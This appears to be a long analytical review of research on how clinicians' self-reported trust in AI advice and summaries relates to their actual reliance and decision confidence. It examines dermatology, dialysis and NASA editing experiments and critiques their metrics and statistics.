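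Studies also count over-reliance in different ways. The AI was wrong in four cases, and the physician's final decision was wrong in two of them. Some researchers would report this as 50% over-reliance. Others would leave out the case where she had made the same mistake before seeing the advice, and report one in three. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* leaves such cases out because nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI or on their own judgment. That seems reasonable for measuring changes of mind, but it ignores the risk that the AI's agreement stopped her from reconsidering.

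RAIR and RSR are often calculated from few cases. If the physician had kept one more right answer, her RSR would have been 100%. A more accurate AI also gives people fewer chances to resist bad advice. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) had only 48 decisions for studying how well physicians resisted wrong advice, and describes its estimates as imprecise.

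### Reliance on a summary

These five measures do not suit summaries, which usually contain no advice to adopt or reject. Physicians also do not normally write their own summary first, so there is no initial answer to compare with the AI's. Raees and Papangelis point out that text from generative AI often has no single correct version, and that researchers have barely explored how to measure appropriate reliance on it. The main options are to measure how much clinicians edit the summary, whether they check its sources, and which of its facts they use in the decision.

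Hospitals can measure editing from their own records. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* mentions edit distance as a common measure for AI-drafted replies to patients. Edit distance is roughly the number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turn the draft into the final text. For AI-drafted notes of clinic visits, *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* reports that physicians changed a median of 9.0% of the words and left 14.9% of the notes untouched. These figures cover the 960 of 7,545 notes for which the vendor supplied the data. Individual physicians' averages ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%, which suggests that the measure depends heavily on habit, and perhaps on specialty, as well as on draft quality.

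The number of changed words is also a poor measure of how much the changes matter. Deleting "no" from "no penicillin allergy" could save a life, while rearranging a paragraph may change nothing of substance. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* similarly criticizes whole-note scores for not showing what content changed. Counting errors before and after review may be more informative. *For the record*, a review of voice technology for clinical notes, cites a reduction in clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8% after people reviewed notes made by speech recognition. None of these measures applies to a covering physician who reads a summary without editing it.

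Source checks can capture what such a reader does. In the interface that Parambath and colleagues tested, a clinician can click on any sentence to see its source, and software could log those clicks. But a click does not prove that she read the source carefully, and a physician who knows the patient may have no reason to click. Clinicians surveyed in *Trusted but Not Fully Verified* reported verifying 70% of AI-drafted content on average, but the survey could not distinguish those who sensibly concentrated on risky passages from those who had become complacent.

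*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) recorded separately how often people followed a system's advice, used its explanations and used the underlying evidence. Those who used the evidence more reported relying on the system less. Counting every click as "engagement with the AI" would therefore mix checking the evidence with relying on the AI.

The most direct way to measure reliance is to trace facts from the AI's summary into the physician's decision. For the 72-year-old woman in the previous section, a researcher could give physicians the second summary, which left out her earlier TIA, along with her full record, and ask them to calculate her stroke risk. A score two points too low would suggest that a physician had treated the summary as complete. The researcher could also give half of the physicians the first summary and half the second. If 18 of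 20 restarted apixaban after the first and only 8 of 20 after the second, the choice of summary would have changed the decision for about half of them. However, this comparison measures the summary's influence on the group and does not show which physicians relied on it. To relate reliance to each physician's trust, the researcher would need several cases per physician.

### Confidence in the decision

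Eight of the studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed asked people to rate their confidence. Some scales run from "not at all sure" to "completely sure" in five or seven steps, while a slider can run from 0% to 100%. If a question has only two possible answers, setting the slider's low end at 50% makes sense, because 50% corresponds to a guess. The handle's starting position may influence the answer, so careful researchers show no handle until the person clicks on the line.

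Confidence ratings given as percentages can be compared with accuracy. Someone who says they are "80% sure" in many cases should be right in about 80% of them. Even a rating from 1 to 7 can show whether someone is more confident in their correct decisions than in their wrong ones.

Suppose that the physician with the 20 pneumonia cases gives these ratings after her final decisions:

| Confidence | Right decisions | Wrong decisions |
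|---|---|---|
| 90% | 6 | 1 |
| 80% | 6 | 1 |
| 70% | 4 | 1 |
| 60% | 0 | 1 |

Her average confidence is 80%, the same as her accuracy. She averages 81% for right decisions and 75% for wrong ones, a small difference. A more general test is to pair every right decision with every wrong one and count how often the right one has the higher rating, with a tie counting as half. The count is 42 out of 64 pairs (16 × 4), or 66%. Chance would give 50%, and perfect discrimination 100%. So her confidence matches her accuracy on average but only weakly indicates which decisions are wrong.

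Researchers should compare each physician's confidence in right and wrong decisions, then average the results across physicians. If they pool everyone's decisions, confidence may look higher for right decisions because the better physicians are also more confident, even if none of them can recognize their own mistakes. The test also needs enough wrong decisions, since four are too few to draw conclusions about one physician.

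### What studies of clinicians measure

Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, reviewed 140 studies. Of the 57 that explicitly measured trust, 41 used self-reports, 19 used interviews or other qualitative methods, 17 observed behaviour and only 6 measured calibration. Some used more than one method.

Twenty-eight of the 57 studies reported gains in subjective trust, confidence or willingness to adopt the AI, while 11 reported changes in clinicians' behaviour, such as accepting more recommendations or overriding fewer. Most of the studies never measured behaviour, so the difference is not evidence that AI changes attitudes more often than behaviour. The group of 28 also combines trust in the system with decision confidence, so it is unclear from this count how often trust itself rose. Strong and colleagues conclude that the literature cannot be used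 to reliably estimate how much stated trust and observed reliance differ.

The imbalance is even larger in research on AI that explains its output. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) lists 29 references under trust and two under reliance. It defines reliance as whether a user is "willing" to hand control to the machine, which is an intention rather than reliance by the definitions used here.

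The studies with the best measures of behaviour rarely involve clinicians. All 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis's review used objective measures of appropriate reliance, but 20 of them tested laypeople or online workers, on tasks such as identifying birds or judging hotel reviews. An exception is Küper and colleagues' experiment, which used such measures with dermatologists.

### Do these measures miss what matters?

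Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025), in *Over-Relying on Reliance*, argue that researchers pay too much attention to trust, reliance, acceptance and performance on the AI's own task, and that these measures often fail to show whether a tool is useful to clinicians.

One of their reasons is that clinicians do not simply accept or reject advice. A physician might adopt the AI's choice of drug but not its dose, or a summary might prompt a question she would not have thought of. Another reason is that an experiment may give the AI an unrealistic role. A recommendation can look influential when participants see it before they decide, but be useless in a hospital where it appears after the physician has placed the order.

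The AI may also do only a small part of the clinician's task. Studies count a wrong diagnosis from an AI as misleading, but Sivaraman and colleagues point out that it might lead a physician to order a test or an early follow-up that helps the patient. Finally, clinicians use AI in unplanned ways, such as showing its explanation to a patient or justifying a decision to colleagues with it.

The objection about partial acceptance is convincing, especially for summaries, and is a good reason to trace facts instead of counting acceptances. The argument about wrong diagnoses is weaker because an unnecessary test can also do harm. Researchers would have to measure what happened after the wrong advice before calling it helpful.

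Sivaraman and colleagues would keep measures of trust and reliance but suggest making experiments more realistic, for example by letting radiologists write their diagnosis in free text instead of accepting or rejecting the AI's. Strong and colleagues recommend combining trust ratings with observed behaviour and measures that compare reliance with the correct answer.

Researchers can also ask clinicians directly how useful a system is. *CHORAL* (2026), which describes a system of AI agents that assesses patients' prognosis, had clinicians rate how useful the system's judgments were, whether they would fit into existing work and whether they helped to identify what needed further checking. But these ratings are also self-reports, and the Stanford physicians' estimates of the time they saved show that such impressions can be unreliable. Clinicians can also rely too much on a tool that is useful,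 because a summary that helps a physician prepare for a night on the ward may still omit an allergy.

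## Do clinicians who report more trust rely on AI more?

Clinicians who report more trust in an AI system tend to rely on it a little more. In experiments that recorded people's decisions, the correlation between trust and reliance was mostly between 0.2 and 0.35. At a correlation of 0.25, trust accounts for about 6% of the variance in reliance. If both measures follow a bell curve, about 58% of people with above-average trust will also rely on AI more than average, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated. A hospital that used a trust questionnaire to find the physicians who rely on AI most would do only slightly better than chance.

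Research on older kinds of automation found something similar. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed studies that measured trust in automation and reliance on it, which they call dependence. The average correlation across people was low, and they conclude that people who trust automation more do not necessarily rely on it more.

In the reviewed experiments that varied how reliable the automation was, higher reliability increased trust ratings twice as fast as it increased dependence. Unlike the correlation, which concerns differences between people, this finding concerns what happens when a system improves. It suggests that if a hospital installs a more accurate tool and trust ratings rise, reliance may not have risen as much.

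### Dermatologists and skin lesions

The most informative study of physicians is Küper and colleagues' experiment with 223 dermatologists, who had an average of 15.5 years of experience. Each dermatologist rated 24 images of skin lesions on a slider from 0 (definitely benign) to 100 (definitely malignant), then saw the AI's rating and could revise their own. The researchers simulated the AI's advice and made it wrong on five images. Participants knew that the AI was about 80% accurate overall, but not which advice was wrong. They also rated five statements about the AI, such as "I believe in the system".

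The dermatologists rarely changed their answers. When their first answer was wrong and the AI was right, they switched to the right answer in 139 of 1,384 cases, a relative AI reliance (RAIR) of 10%. When their first answer was right and the AI was wrong, they kept it in 487 of 569 cases, a relative self-reliance (RSR) of 85.6%. Their accuracy rose from 63.9% to 64.9%, but it would have been 79% if they had adopted every AI recommendation.

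Taken literally, these figures mean the dermatologists gave in to wrong advice (14.4% of cases) more often than they accepted right advice (10%). The scoring probably exaggerates this. An answer counted as right only if the slider was at 40 or below for a benign lesion, or at 61 or above for a malignant one. A dermatologist who moved from 35 to 45 on a benign lesion therefore lost a right answer, although she still leaned towards benign. One who started at 65 had to move to 40 or below to gain a right answer. The weight of advice does not depend on these cut-offs, and it was slightly higher for right advice than for wrong.

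Trust predicted all three measures of reliance. Dermatologists who trusted the AI more gave its advice more weight, had a higher RAIR and had a lower RSR. For the weight of advice, the paper reports that trust explained 5.8% of the variance. For RAIR and RSR it reports 24.1% and 21%, which would make trust a much better predictor of these two. But those figures do not fit the paper's own test results. In a regression with one predictor, the share of variance explained follows from the F statistic:

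R² = F / (F + df)

Here df, the degrees of freedom, is 222 according to the paper.

| Measure of reliance | F | Variance explained, as printed | Variance explained, from F | Correlation with trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of advice | 13.6 | 5.8% | 5.8% | 0.24 |
| RAIR | 13.9 | 24.1% | 5.9% | 0.24 |
| RSR | 10.2 | 21% | 4.4% | −0.21 |

The reported 24.1% and 21% nearly equal the correlations of 0.24 and 0.21, so the paper seems to give r where it should give r². Its discussion repeats that trust explained up to 24.1% of the variance in reliance, but the correct figure is about 6%.

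Küper and colleagues also expected the link between trust and reliance to depend on how sure the dermatologists were of their first answer, but found no sign of this. Dermatologists who were more confident at first gave the advice less weight, but trust made about the same difference whether they were confident or not. The researchers inferred confidence from the slider, counting answers near either end as confident, so asking the dermatologists directly might have given a different result.

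Few other studies of clinicians allow this kind of comparison. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies with at least 30 clinicians each, and only five measured attitudes, actions and performance together. The review still concludes that clinicians' attitudes to AI "consistently predicted" whether they accepted its recommendations. According to its discussion, 10 of 11 studies support this.

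That count makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Only four of the eleven studies measured trust in AI, and one of these was Küper and colleagues' experiment. Five measured clinicians' confidence in their own ability. Others inferred an attitude to AI from whether clinicians accepted advice more readily when they thought it came from a person. The review's results section describes four studies in which clinicians with less favourable attitudes were less willing to accept AI advice, and one that found no effect. A count of studies also doesn't show how strong the relationship is, since a study with a correlation of 0.24 can count as support.

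### Deciding before or after the advice

An experiment with members of the public produced almost the same correlation as the one with dermatologists. In *Not All Trust is the Same*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026) asked 298 people to imagine working in a university's student support office. Participants read about the grades, family background and tuition debts of 15 students and predicted whether each would graduate or drop out. A simulated AI also made a prediction for each student, and four of its predictions were wrong. About half of the participants (152) saw the AI's prediction immediately, while the other 146 first made their own decision and could then change it.

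Self-reported trust correlated at 0.25 with the agreement rate (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.35). Among the 146 participants who decided first, it also correlated at 0.25 with the switch rate (0.09 to 0.39). The two measures of behaviour correlated at 0.70 with each other, partly because every switch to the AI's answer also adds to the agreement rate. Their correlation still suggests that the choice of measure does not fully explain the low correlation with trust.

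The correlation between self-reported trust and the agreement rate is also hard to interpret. Participants answered the trust questionnaire at the end, and some may have trusted the AI because it had agreed with their hunches. They would report high trust and have a high agreement rate even if the AI had never changed their minds.

Spillner and colleagues also found that different factors affect trust and reliance. People who felt they knew more about university studies reported more trust in the AI but did not follow it more. Explanations of the AI's predictions were associated with higher trust among people who decided before seeing the prediction (3.34 out of 5, compared with 3.20 without explanations) and lower trust among those who saw it immediately (3.09 compared with 3.25). The explanations had no clear effect on reliance in either group.

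In Spillner and colleagues' experiment, having participants decide before they saw the AI's prediction increased over-reliance, which the researchers had not expected. It raised the odds that a participant would accept a wrong prediction by a factor of about 1.6. Some designers of AI tools recommend this order so that users think for themselves first, and an earlier experiment by Buçinca and colleagues had found that it reduced over-reliance. Spillner and colleagues suggest that people who had already put time into a case were more open to the AI's view, but this is a guess. Their participants also had no reward for being right, so the result may not apply to clinicians. An experiment with veterinary radiologists, which Spillner and colleagues cite, found that those who decided first agreed with the AI less often.

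Küper and colleagues, like other researchers, had participants make a decision before seeing the AI's advice, to test whether the advice changed their minds. If deciding first changes how much people rely on the AI, such experiments may over- or underestimate reliance in ordinary use. For example, a physician who opens an AI summary at the start of a night shift usually reads it before forming a view of the patient.

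### A higher correlation from rankings

*Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (Yan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports a much higher correlation. In the study, three physicians reviewed three models' answers to 315 cases, mostly from medical examinations and textbooks. Each case included an image and a question about diagnosis, treatment or testing. One model, GPT-o3 with tools, could look up guidelines, analyse images and use clinical calculators, and it displayed these steps. The other two were GPT-o3 without tools and the older GPT-4o.

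For trust, the physicians compared the written reasoning of the two versions of GPT-o3 and judged which one's professional competence they were willing to trust. They could also reject both. For reliance, they ranked the three models' final answers by how willing they would be to adopt them. They did not know which model had produced which text. The results for GPT-o3 with tools were:

| Reasoning | Answer ranked first | Answer ranked second | Answer ranked third |
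|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred (265 cases) | 153 | 97 | 15 |
| Not preferred (50 cases) | 1 | 4 | 45 |

The correlation was 0.608 (Spearman's rho, which uses the order of the values instead of the values themselves). Much of it comes from the 50 cases in the bottom row, where the physicians ranked the answer last 45 times.

Yan and colleagues call the ranking "behavioral reliance", but it measures intention rather than reliance as defined here. The physicians stated which answer they would be most willing to adopt. They did not decide anything about a patient, and the researchers did not record what the physicians would have done without the AI. The physicians also had to rank one answer first in every case, even if they would have rejected all three.

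The agreement between the two judgements is also unsurprising, because the same physician made both about the same case. If she knew the diagnosis, or thought she did, she would tend to prefer the reasoning that led to it and rank that answer first. The two judgements would then correlate strongly even if trust had no influence on the ranking.

More importantly, the correlation compares cases, not physicians. It shows that a physician who likes a model's reasoning on a case tends to like its answer to that case. Testing whether physicians who trust AI more also rely on it more would require comparing many physicians, and the study had three.

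In this study, the model with tools was right in only 110 of the 315 cases. The physicians ranked its answer first in 154 cases, and 105 of these answers were correct. Of the 161 answers they ranked second or third, only 5 were correct. Their willingness to adopt an answer therefore followed its accuracy quite closely, perhaps partly because they could compare it with two others, which a clinician using a single tool cannot do.

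The other 49 answers that they ranked first were wrong. Yan and colleagues count these answers, which made up 24% of the model's wrong answers, as over-reliance. Some may have been the best of three bad answers. The scoring was also lenient, because the models could name up to five answers per case and another language model marked the output correct if it contained the reference answer.

### Why ratings match other ratings better than behaviour

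In a questionnaire study by Kopka and colleagues, people's reported trust was more closely related to their answers on other trust scales than to their behavior. The study's new scale of trust in health advice correlated at 0.67 with an established scale of trust in automation and at 0.53 with a scale of general propensity to trust technology, but at only 0.35 with whether people switched to the AI's advice. A set of questions about distrust correlated even more weakly with switching, at −0.19, although it correlated at −0.79 with the questions about trust.

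One reason answers to two questionnaires correlate is that the same person fills in both within a few minutes, in the same mood. Some people tend to choose high numbers and others stay near the middle, whatever the question. The statements are often similar too. A clinician who has just agreed that she feels "positive about relying on the AI's advice" will probably also agree that the system is reliable, if only to be consistent. These influences don't affect whether she changes her mind about a skin lesion after seeing the AI's advice.

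Measures of behaviour also contain more chance variation. Küper and colleagues' trust scale had an internal consistency of 0.9. But each dermatologist had on average only about six cases that counted towards RAIR, and fewer than three that counted towards RSR. With so few cases, a person's score depends heavily on which images happened to be difficult. Chance variation of this kind lowers the correlation that researchers observe:

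observed r = true r × √(reliability of the first measure × reliability of the second)

Reliability is the share of the variance in a measure that reflects lasting differences between people. If reliability were 0.9 for trust and 0.4 for RAIR, and the true correlation between them were 0.4, the observed correlation would be 0.4 × √(0.9 × 0.4), or 0.24, which is what Küper and colleagues found. The paper does not report the reliability of RAIR, so the value of 0.4 used for it here is an assumption. Even a true correlation of 0.4 would leave 84% of the variance in reliance unexplained.

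Factors other than trust probably explain the rest. Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, lists the automation's accuracy, task difficulty and earlier experience with the system alongside trust. Jackson and colleagues describe two studies in which clinicians who were less sure of themselves switched to the AI's answer more often. In another study, clinicians under time pressure relied on the AI enough to make up for the accuracy they would otherwise have lost.

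People can rely more on a source they trust less if it is easier to consult. *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), a small interview study of students, found that they trusted human experts more than AI but relied more on AI, which the paper attributes partly to social barriers to asking an expert. Something similar could easily happen in a hospital at night. A covering physician may trust her colleague's memory of the patient far more than the AI summary, but use the summary because she hesitates to wake him.

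In Kopka and colleagues' study, questions about the advice people had just read predicted switching better than questions about technology in general. A hospital that wants to predict how its physicians will use a summary tool should therefore ask them about particular summaries, and preferably observe what they do with those summaries.

### Clinical experience

More experienced clinicians often report less trust in AI. In Küper and colleagues' experiment, dermatologists with more years in the field trusted the AI less and gave its advice less weight. They were less likely to adopt correct advice, but also less likely to let wrong advice change a correct answer. The drop in the weight of advice that the researchers attribute to lower trust was about 0.001 per year of experience, or 0.03 over 30 years. This is small, but the average weight of advice was only about 0.1.

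Jackson and colleagues found a similar pattern in attitudes but a less consistent one in behaviour. In four of five studies, experts trusted the AI less than non-experts did or found it less helpful. In five of ten studies, experts agreed with the AI's recommendations less often than non-experts did; the other five showed no clear relationship between expertise and agreement.

Jackson and colleagues suggest that trust may be naturally appropriate across whole groups of clinicians, because experts have the least to gain from AI and also trust it least. This is reasonable where experts are more accurate, but the dermatologists' accuracy was unrelated to their years of experience. Those with up to five years scored 63.5% before the advice and 64.3% after it, and those with more than five years scored 64.1% and 65.2%. The AI was right on 79% of the images, so the experienced dermatologists had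 about as much to gain from it as their less experienced colleagues. Their lower trust led them to reject some correct advice as well as some wrong advice.

The most recent study, *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026), found that participants with more than ten years of experience reported almost the same trust in AI recommendations, on average, as the others. It tested 59 nurses and 9 physicians from an online panel. Each read 21 short descriptions of fictional patients, with a diagnosis and recommendation written by a language model. They accepted or rejected each recommendation, then rated their trust in it from 1 to 7. With only 68 people, the study could have missed a difference of up to about half a point between the two experience groups.

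More experienced participants may have trusted the AI more selectively. Participants tended to rate wrong recommendations lower than right ones, but the gap was 0.7 points larger among those with more experience. Selective distrust is more useful than rating all of the AI's advice lower. The finding comes from an exploratory analysis with many comparisons, so it needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it. The researchers also could not verify that the participants were clinicians.

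### Reliance on right and wrong advice

A positive correlation between trust and reliance does not show that the reliance is appropriate. In Küper and colleagues' experiment, dermatologists who reported more trust tended to adopt right advice more (0.24) and, to nearly the same degree, to resist wrong advice less (−0.21). They seem to have been more willing to follow advice of either kind, and these figures give no sign that they were better at telling good advice from bad.

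Whether relying on the AI more helps depends on how accurate it is compared with the clinician. In 1,953 cases, either the dermatologist's first answer or the AI's advice was right, but not both. The AI was right in 1,384 of them, so following it more often would have helped, and most of the dermatologists arguably trusted it too little. Choudhury and colleagues made their AI wrong in 11 of every 21 cases, so a clinician who accepted all its recommendations would have been right less than half the time. If trust and reliance correlated at 0.25 in both experiments, clinicians who reported more trust would tend to get more answers right in the first and probably more wrong in the second.

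People may over-rely on AI even when their trust partly follows its accuracy. Before getting any feedback on the case, Choudhury and colleagues' participants rated their trust in wrong recommendations 0.77 points lower than in right ones. They still accepted half of the wrong recommendations (374 of 748), compared with about 84% of the right ones.

These results are compatible because the decision was yes or no, while trust had seven levels. If a nurse accepts any recommendation she would rate at 4 or above, a subtle error might lower her rating from 6 to 5, as it should, without changing her decision. Choudhury and colleagues did not test whether participants accepted the recommendations they trusted most, so their data do not show how often this happened. One of their three trust questions also asked how likely the participant was to act on the recommendation, which makes it harder to explain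 why participants gave low ratings to advice they then accepted.

*Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of ways to measure how well people use generative AI, argues that a high or low trust score cannot by itself establish good judgement. To rely on AI appropriately, people must also adjust their trust to evidence about the system's performance and act in ways that suit the risk of the task.

Choudhury and colleagues contrast their result with that of the dermatologists, who switched from a right answer to a wrong one after wrong advice in only 14.4% of cases. Choudhury and colleagues suggest that the dermatologists' specialist training and the different tasks may explain the difference. Part of the difference arises because the studies counted cases differently. The dermatologists' figure includes only cases in which they were right at first, while Choudhury and colleagues counted every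 wrong recommendation that a participant accepted. The dermatologists' final answer was wrong in 625 (56%) of all 1,115 cases with wrong advice, but in 543 of those 625 they had been wrong before they saw the advice.

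## Are people who trust an AI summary more confident in their final decision?

People who trust an AI summary are probably more confident in their final decision, but the evidence is indirect. A brief search found no study that correlates clinicians' trust in an AI summary with their confidence in the decision they make after reading it. The closest studies either tested people who were not clinicians or did not report how clinicians' trust and confidence ratings were related.

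Choudhury and colleagues measured nurses' and physicians' trust and general self-confidence, but not their confidence in a particular decision. Participants rated statements such as "I achieve the goals I set for myself", which a nurse could agree with while doubting every diagnosis in the experiment. The researchers also point out that self-doubt can lower trust ratings. For example, a clinician who doubts that she can use AI safely may report low trust in it even if it is reliable.

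*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2024) reports that dermatologists trusted a diagnostic system more, and were more confident in their own diagnoses, when the system explained its advice. The system was not a language model, and the result doesn't show that trust and confidence rose in the same people. Both averages would still have gone up if half of the dermatologists had gained only trust and the other half only confidence.

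### Scientists editing a model's text

Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) report the most relevant coefficients in *PaperTrail*. They tested 26 scientists and engineers at NASA, and excluded 12 others for reasons such as rushing through the tasks or typing gibberish. Participants worked with four papers about missions to Mars that they did not know well. They edited a language model's 300-word synthesis of the papers in one task, and its defence of one paper against likely criticism in the other. They could ask the model questions about the papers as they worked.

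Each participant used a different interface for each task. The plain interface linked the model's answers to passages in the papers, much as commercial chatbots do. The other, called PaperTrail, split each answer into claims and matched them with evidence. It marked claims that the papers did not support and showed claims from the papers that the answer had left out.

After each task, participants filled in a questionnaire about their trust in the model. They also rated their confidence in their own edits and in the quality of the finished text, each from 1 to 7. The researchers measured reliance as the similarity between the model's draft and the final text, where 1 means the participant left the draft unedited.

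| | Plain interface | PaperTrail |
|---|---|---|
| Average trust (1 to 7) | 4.22 | 3.68 |
| Average confidence (1 to 7) | 4.27 | 4.05 |
| Average reliance (0 to 1) | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Correlation of trust with confidence | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Correlation of trust with reliance | 0.57 | 0.06 |
| Correlation of confidence with reliance | 0.24 | −0.06 |

Participants who trusted the model more were also more confident in their work, whichever interface they used. A correlation of 0.6 means that the two ratings shared about 36% of their variance, far more than trust and reliance shared in most of the experiments in the previous section. Martin-Boyle and colleagues give no confidence intervals, but with 26 people the 95% interval for either coefficient runs from roughly 0.25 to 0.8, so the relationship could be modest or very strong.

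With the plain interface, participants who trusted the model more also left more of its text unedited. With PaperTrail, this relationship disappeared. The researchers suggest that the detailed evidence may have made people's use of the model's text depend less on their general trust in it. That is possible, but the intervals for the two correlations overlap (roughly 0.2 to 0.8 and −0.35 to 0.45). Time pressure may also have affected the measure of reliance. More than half of the participants mentioned the limit of about 20 minutes per task. One spent the time questioning the model and made no edits, so they count as fully reliant even though questioning the model is a way of checking it.

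The experiment leaves open whether lower trust reduces confidence. Trust was 0.54 points lower with PaperTrail, a statistically significant difference, but the 0.22-point drop in confidence was not significant. If confidence fell with trust at the rate seen between participants, it would have dropped by about 0.4 points. With so few people, the observed drop is compatible with both that and no change.

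The two confidence questions are closer to asking how a physician feels when she edits and signs an AI-drafted discharge summary than how she feels about a decision like a prescription. Participants also kept most of the model's draft, so they were largely rating the model's writing when they rated the final text, and that alone would make trust and confidence correlate.

### Clinicians assessing patients' risk

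In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*, Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2026) asked clinicians how confident they were in decisions about particular patients. They also measured trust, but they do not report the correlation between the two.

The study tested AICare, a system that uses data from a patient's past visits to estimate the risk of dying within a year for people on long-term dialysis, or of a premature birth for women expecting more than one baby. AICare plots the risk over time, lists the measurements that contributed most to it, and adds a short interpretation written by a language model. The trust ratings therefore cover much more than the language model's text.

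The 16 participants worked in nephrology (kidney medicine) or obstetrics at hospitals in China. Most were physicians, but two were nurses and two were medical students. Each assessed ten patients, five with AICare and five with a static display of the same kind of data, and rated their confidence in each assessment from 1 to 5. At the end, they rated AICare on the 12 statements of the Trust in Automation Scale.

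Average trust was 5.18 out of 7. Average confidence was 3.71 with AICare and 3.29 without it, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.018). Zhu and colleagues could compare accuracy for only eight participants, who were right in 29 of 40 assessments with AICare (72.5%) and 25 of 40 without it (62.5%). The difference in accuracy was not statistically significant (p = 0.619), but a comparison this small could miss a real improvement. The experiment therefore doesn't establish whether the increase in confidence was justified.

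The results by seniority are somewhat concerning. Among the eight participants, the three whom the researchers classed as junior were right less often with AICare (9 of 15 assessments) than without it (11 of 15). The five senior participants were right more often with it (20 of 25) than without it (14 of 25). Yet across all 16 participants, confidence rose more among the junior ones (from 3.00 to 3.69) than among the senior ones (from 3.51 to 3.73). The samples are far too small to show that AICare gave junior clinicians false confidence, but the pattern is what one would expect if it did.

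Zhu and colleagues also give average trust and confidence for each department, which allows a rough comparison of the two:

| Department | Participants | Trust (1 to 7) | Confidence without AICare (1 to 5) | Confidence with AICare (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nephrology, regional hospital | 8 | 5.54 | 3.63 | 3.90 |
| Nephrology, national hospital | 5 | 5.07 | 3.00 | 3.72 |
| Obstetrics, national hospital | 3 | 4.42 | 2.87 | 3.20 |

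The departments that trusted AICare more were also more confident when they used it. But they ranked in the same order of confidence without it, so trust in AICare is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The department with the highest trust also gained the least confidence. Data from three small groups can't settle the question, but they show why researchers should also measure confidence without the AI. Otherwise, researchers may credit the AI for confidence that people already had.

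Zhu and colleagues attribute the gain in confidence to checking. One chief physician described using AICare as "a process of verification and comparison", in which she tested whether her own reasoning agreed with the data. They present it as an advantage that checking allows clinicians to "decouple their confidence from the model's raw accuracy", but this is an advantage only if the checks catch the model's errors. A clinician whose own wrong guess matches a wrong prediction will also become more confident.

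Some checks caught errors. The language model's text flagged a digestive disease in a patient whose data showed none, and the same chief physician said that a doctor cannot trust a conclusion that contradicts clinical common sense. The paper does not report whether participants who found such errors became less confident in their assessments.

### Lowering trust with warnings

Another way to study the relationship is to lower people's trust and see whether their confidence falls too. Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, did this with 500 adults in the United States. One group of 384 read a series of cards, each of which described one risk of language models, gave an example conversation about health, and explained what was wrong with the model's answer. The other 116 saw only the usual short notice that AI can make mistakes. Everyone then read the same five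 chatbot conversations, on subjects from diabetes to loneliness, and answered questions about trust and confidence.

Average trust was 2.73 out of 5 among people who had read the cards and 3.13 among those who had not. Confidence was 3.85 and 3.97 respectively, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.227). Trust can therefore fall without a clear change in confidence, at least for the kind of confidence Zhou and colleagues measured.

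Zhou and colleagues asked participants how confident they were "in deciding when and whether to use LLMs" for health information. That differs from a physician's confidence in a treatment, and one could rise while the other falls. Someone who has just read that models invent medical facts may feel surer that she should not ask one about her medication. Zhou and colleagues had expected the cards to raise confidence. Their result is therefore weak evidence about whether a physician who loses trust in a summary would also become less sure of her prescription.

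Participants also differed in ways the flat average doesn't show. Before reading any cards, everyone answered two quiz questions about language models. Among people who saw only the short notice, those who scored lowest reported the most trust and confidence. The cards reduced trust more among people with low scores, and only people with high scores became more confident. Participants' comments suggest why the others did not. Many wrote that they would be careful and verify important information, but few said what they would verify or how.

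### Explanations of skin diagnoses

Whether people's confidence is justified depends on how accurate their decisions are. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared confidence with accuracy in 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians. They describe "misplaced trust" in the AI's explanations, but they inferred trust from whether people followed the AI's advice. Their experiment therefore concerns reliance and confidence, not self-reported trust.

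Each participant diagnosed 12 photographs of skin twice, once with an AI's help and once without, and rated their confidence each time. Some saw only the AI's prediction and its level of certainty. Others also saw a heat map of the parts of the photograph that influenced the prediction, a set of similar images, or an explanation written by GPT-4V, an older language model that can interpret images.

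The lay people had to distinguish melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from ordinary moles. The AI was right on 10 of each person's 12 images. With its help, average accuracy rose from 69.7% to 75.8%, but the effect depended on whether the AI was right:

| Change in lay people's accuracy, in percentage points | Prediction only | Prediction with the language model's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| All images | +4.8 | +7.7 |
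| Images on which the AI was right | +8.6 | +13.4 |
| Images on which the AI was wrong | −14.6 | −21.1 |

Written explanations made people more likely to follow the AI whether or not it was right. The explanations helped overall because the AI was right five times out of six. If it had been right only half the time and the effects had stayed the same, the explanations would have lowered accuracy by about 4 points. The quality of an explanation seems to have mattered little to lay people. *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, an MIT IMES article about the study, reports that they found explanations more convincing when the wording was vague or generic.

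The physicians had a harder task because they had to type in up to three possible diagnoses for each image, with no short list to choose from. Their first diagnosis was right in 11.5% of cases without AI and about 33% with it. The prediction alone added 25.8 percentage points and the prediction with a written explanation added 17.7, but the difference between the two was not statistically significant.

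Xu and colleagues conclude that physicians resist the AI's errors, because wrong predictions hardly changed their accuracy. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the physicians were right only about one time in nine without help, so their accuracy had little room to fall. A comparison with 320 medical students partly answers this objection. The students did the same task and relied on the AI more than the physicians did, whether it was right or wrong, so expertise probably gives some protection. It is hard to tell how much, because nearly everyone starts out wrong on this task.

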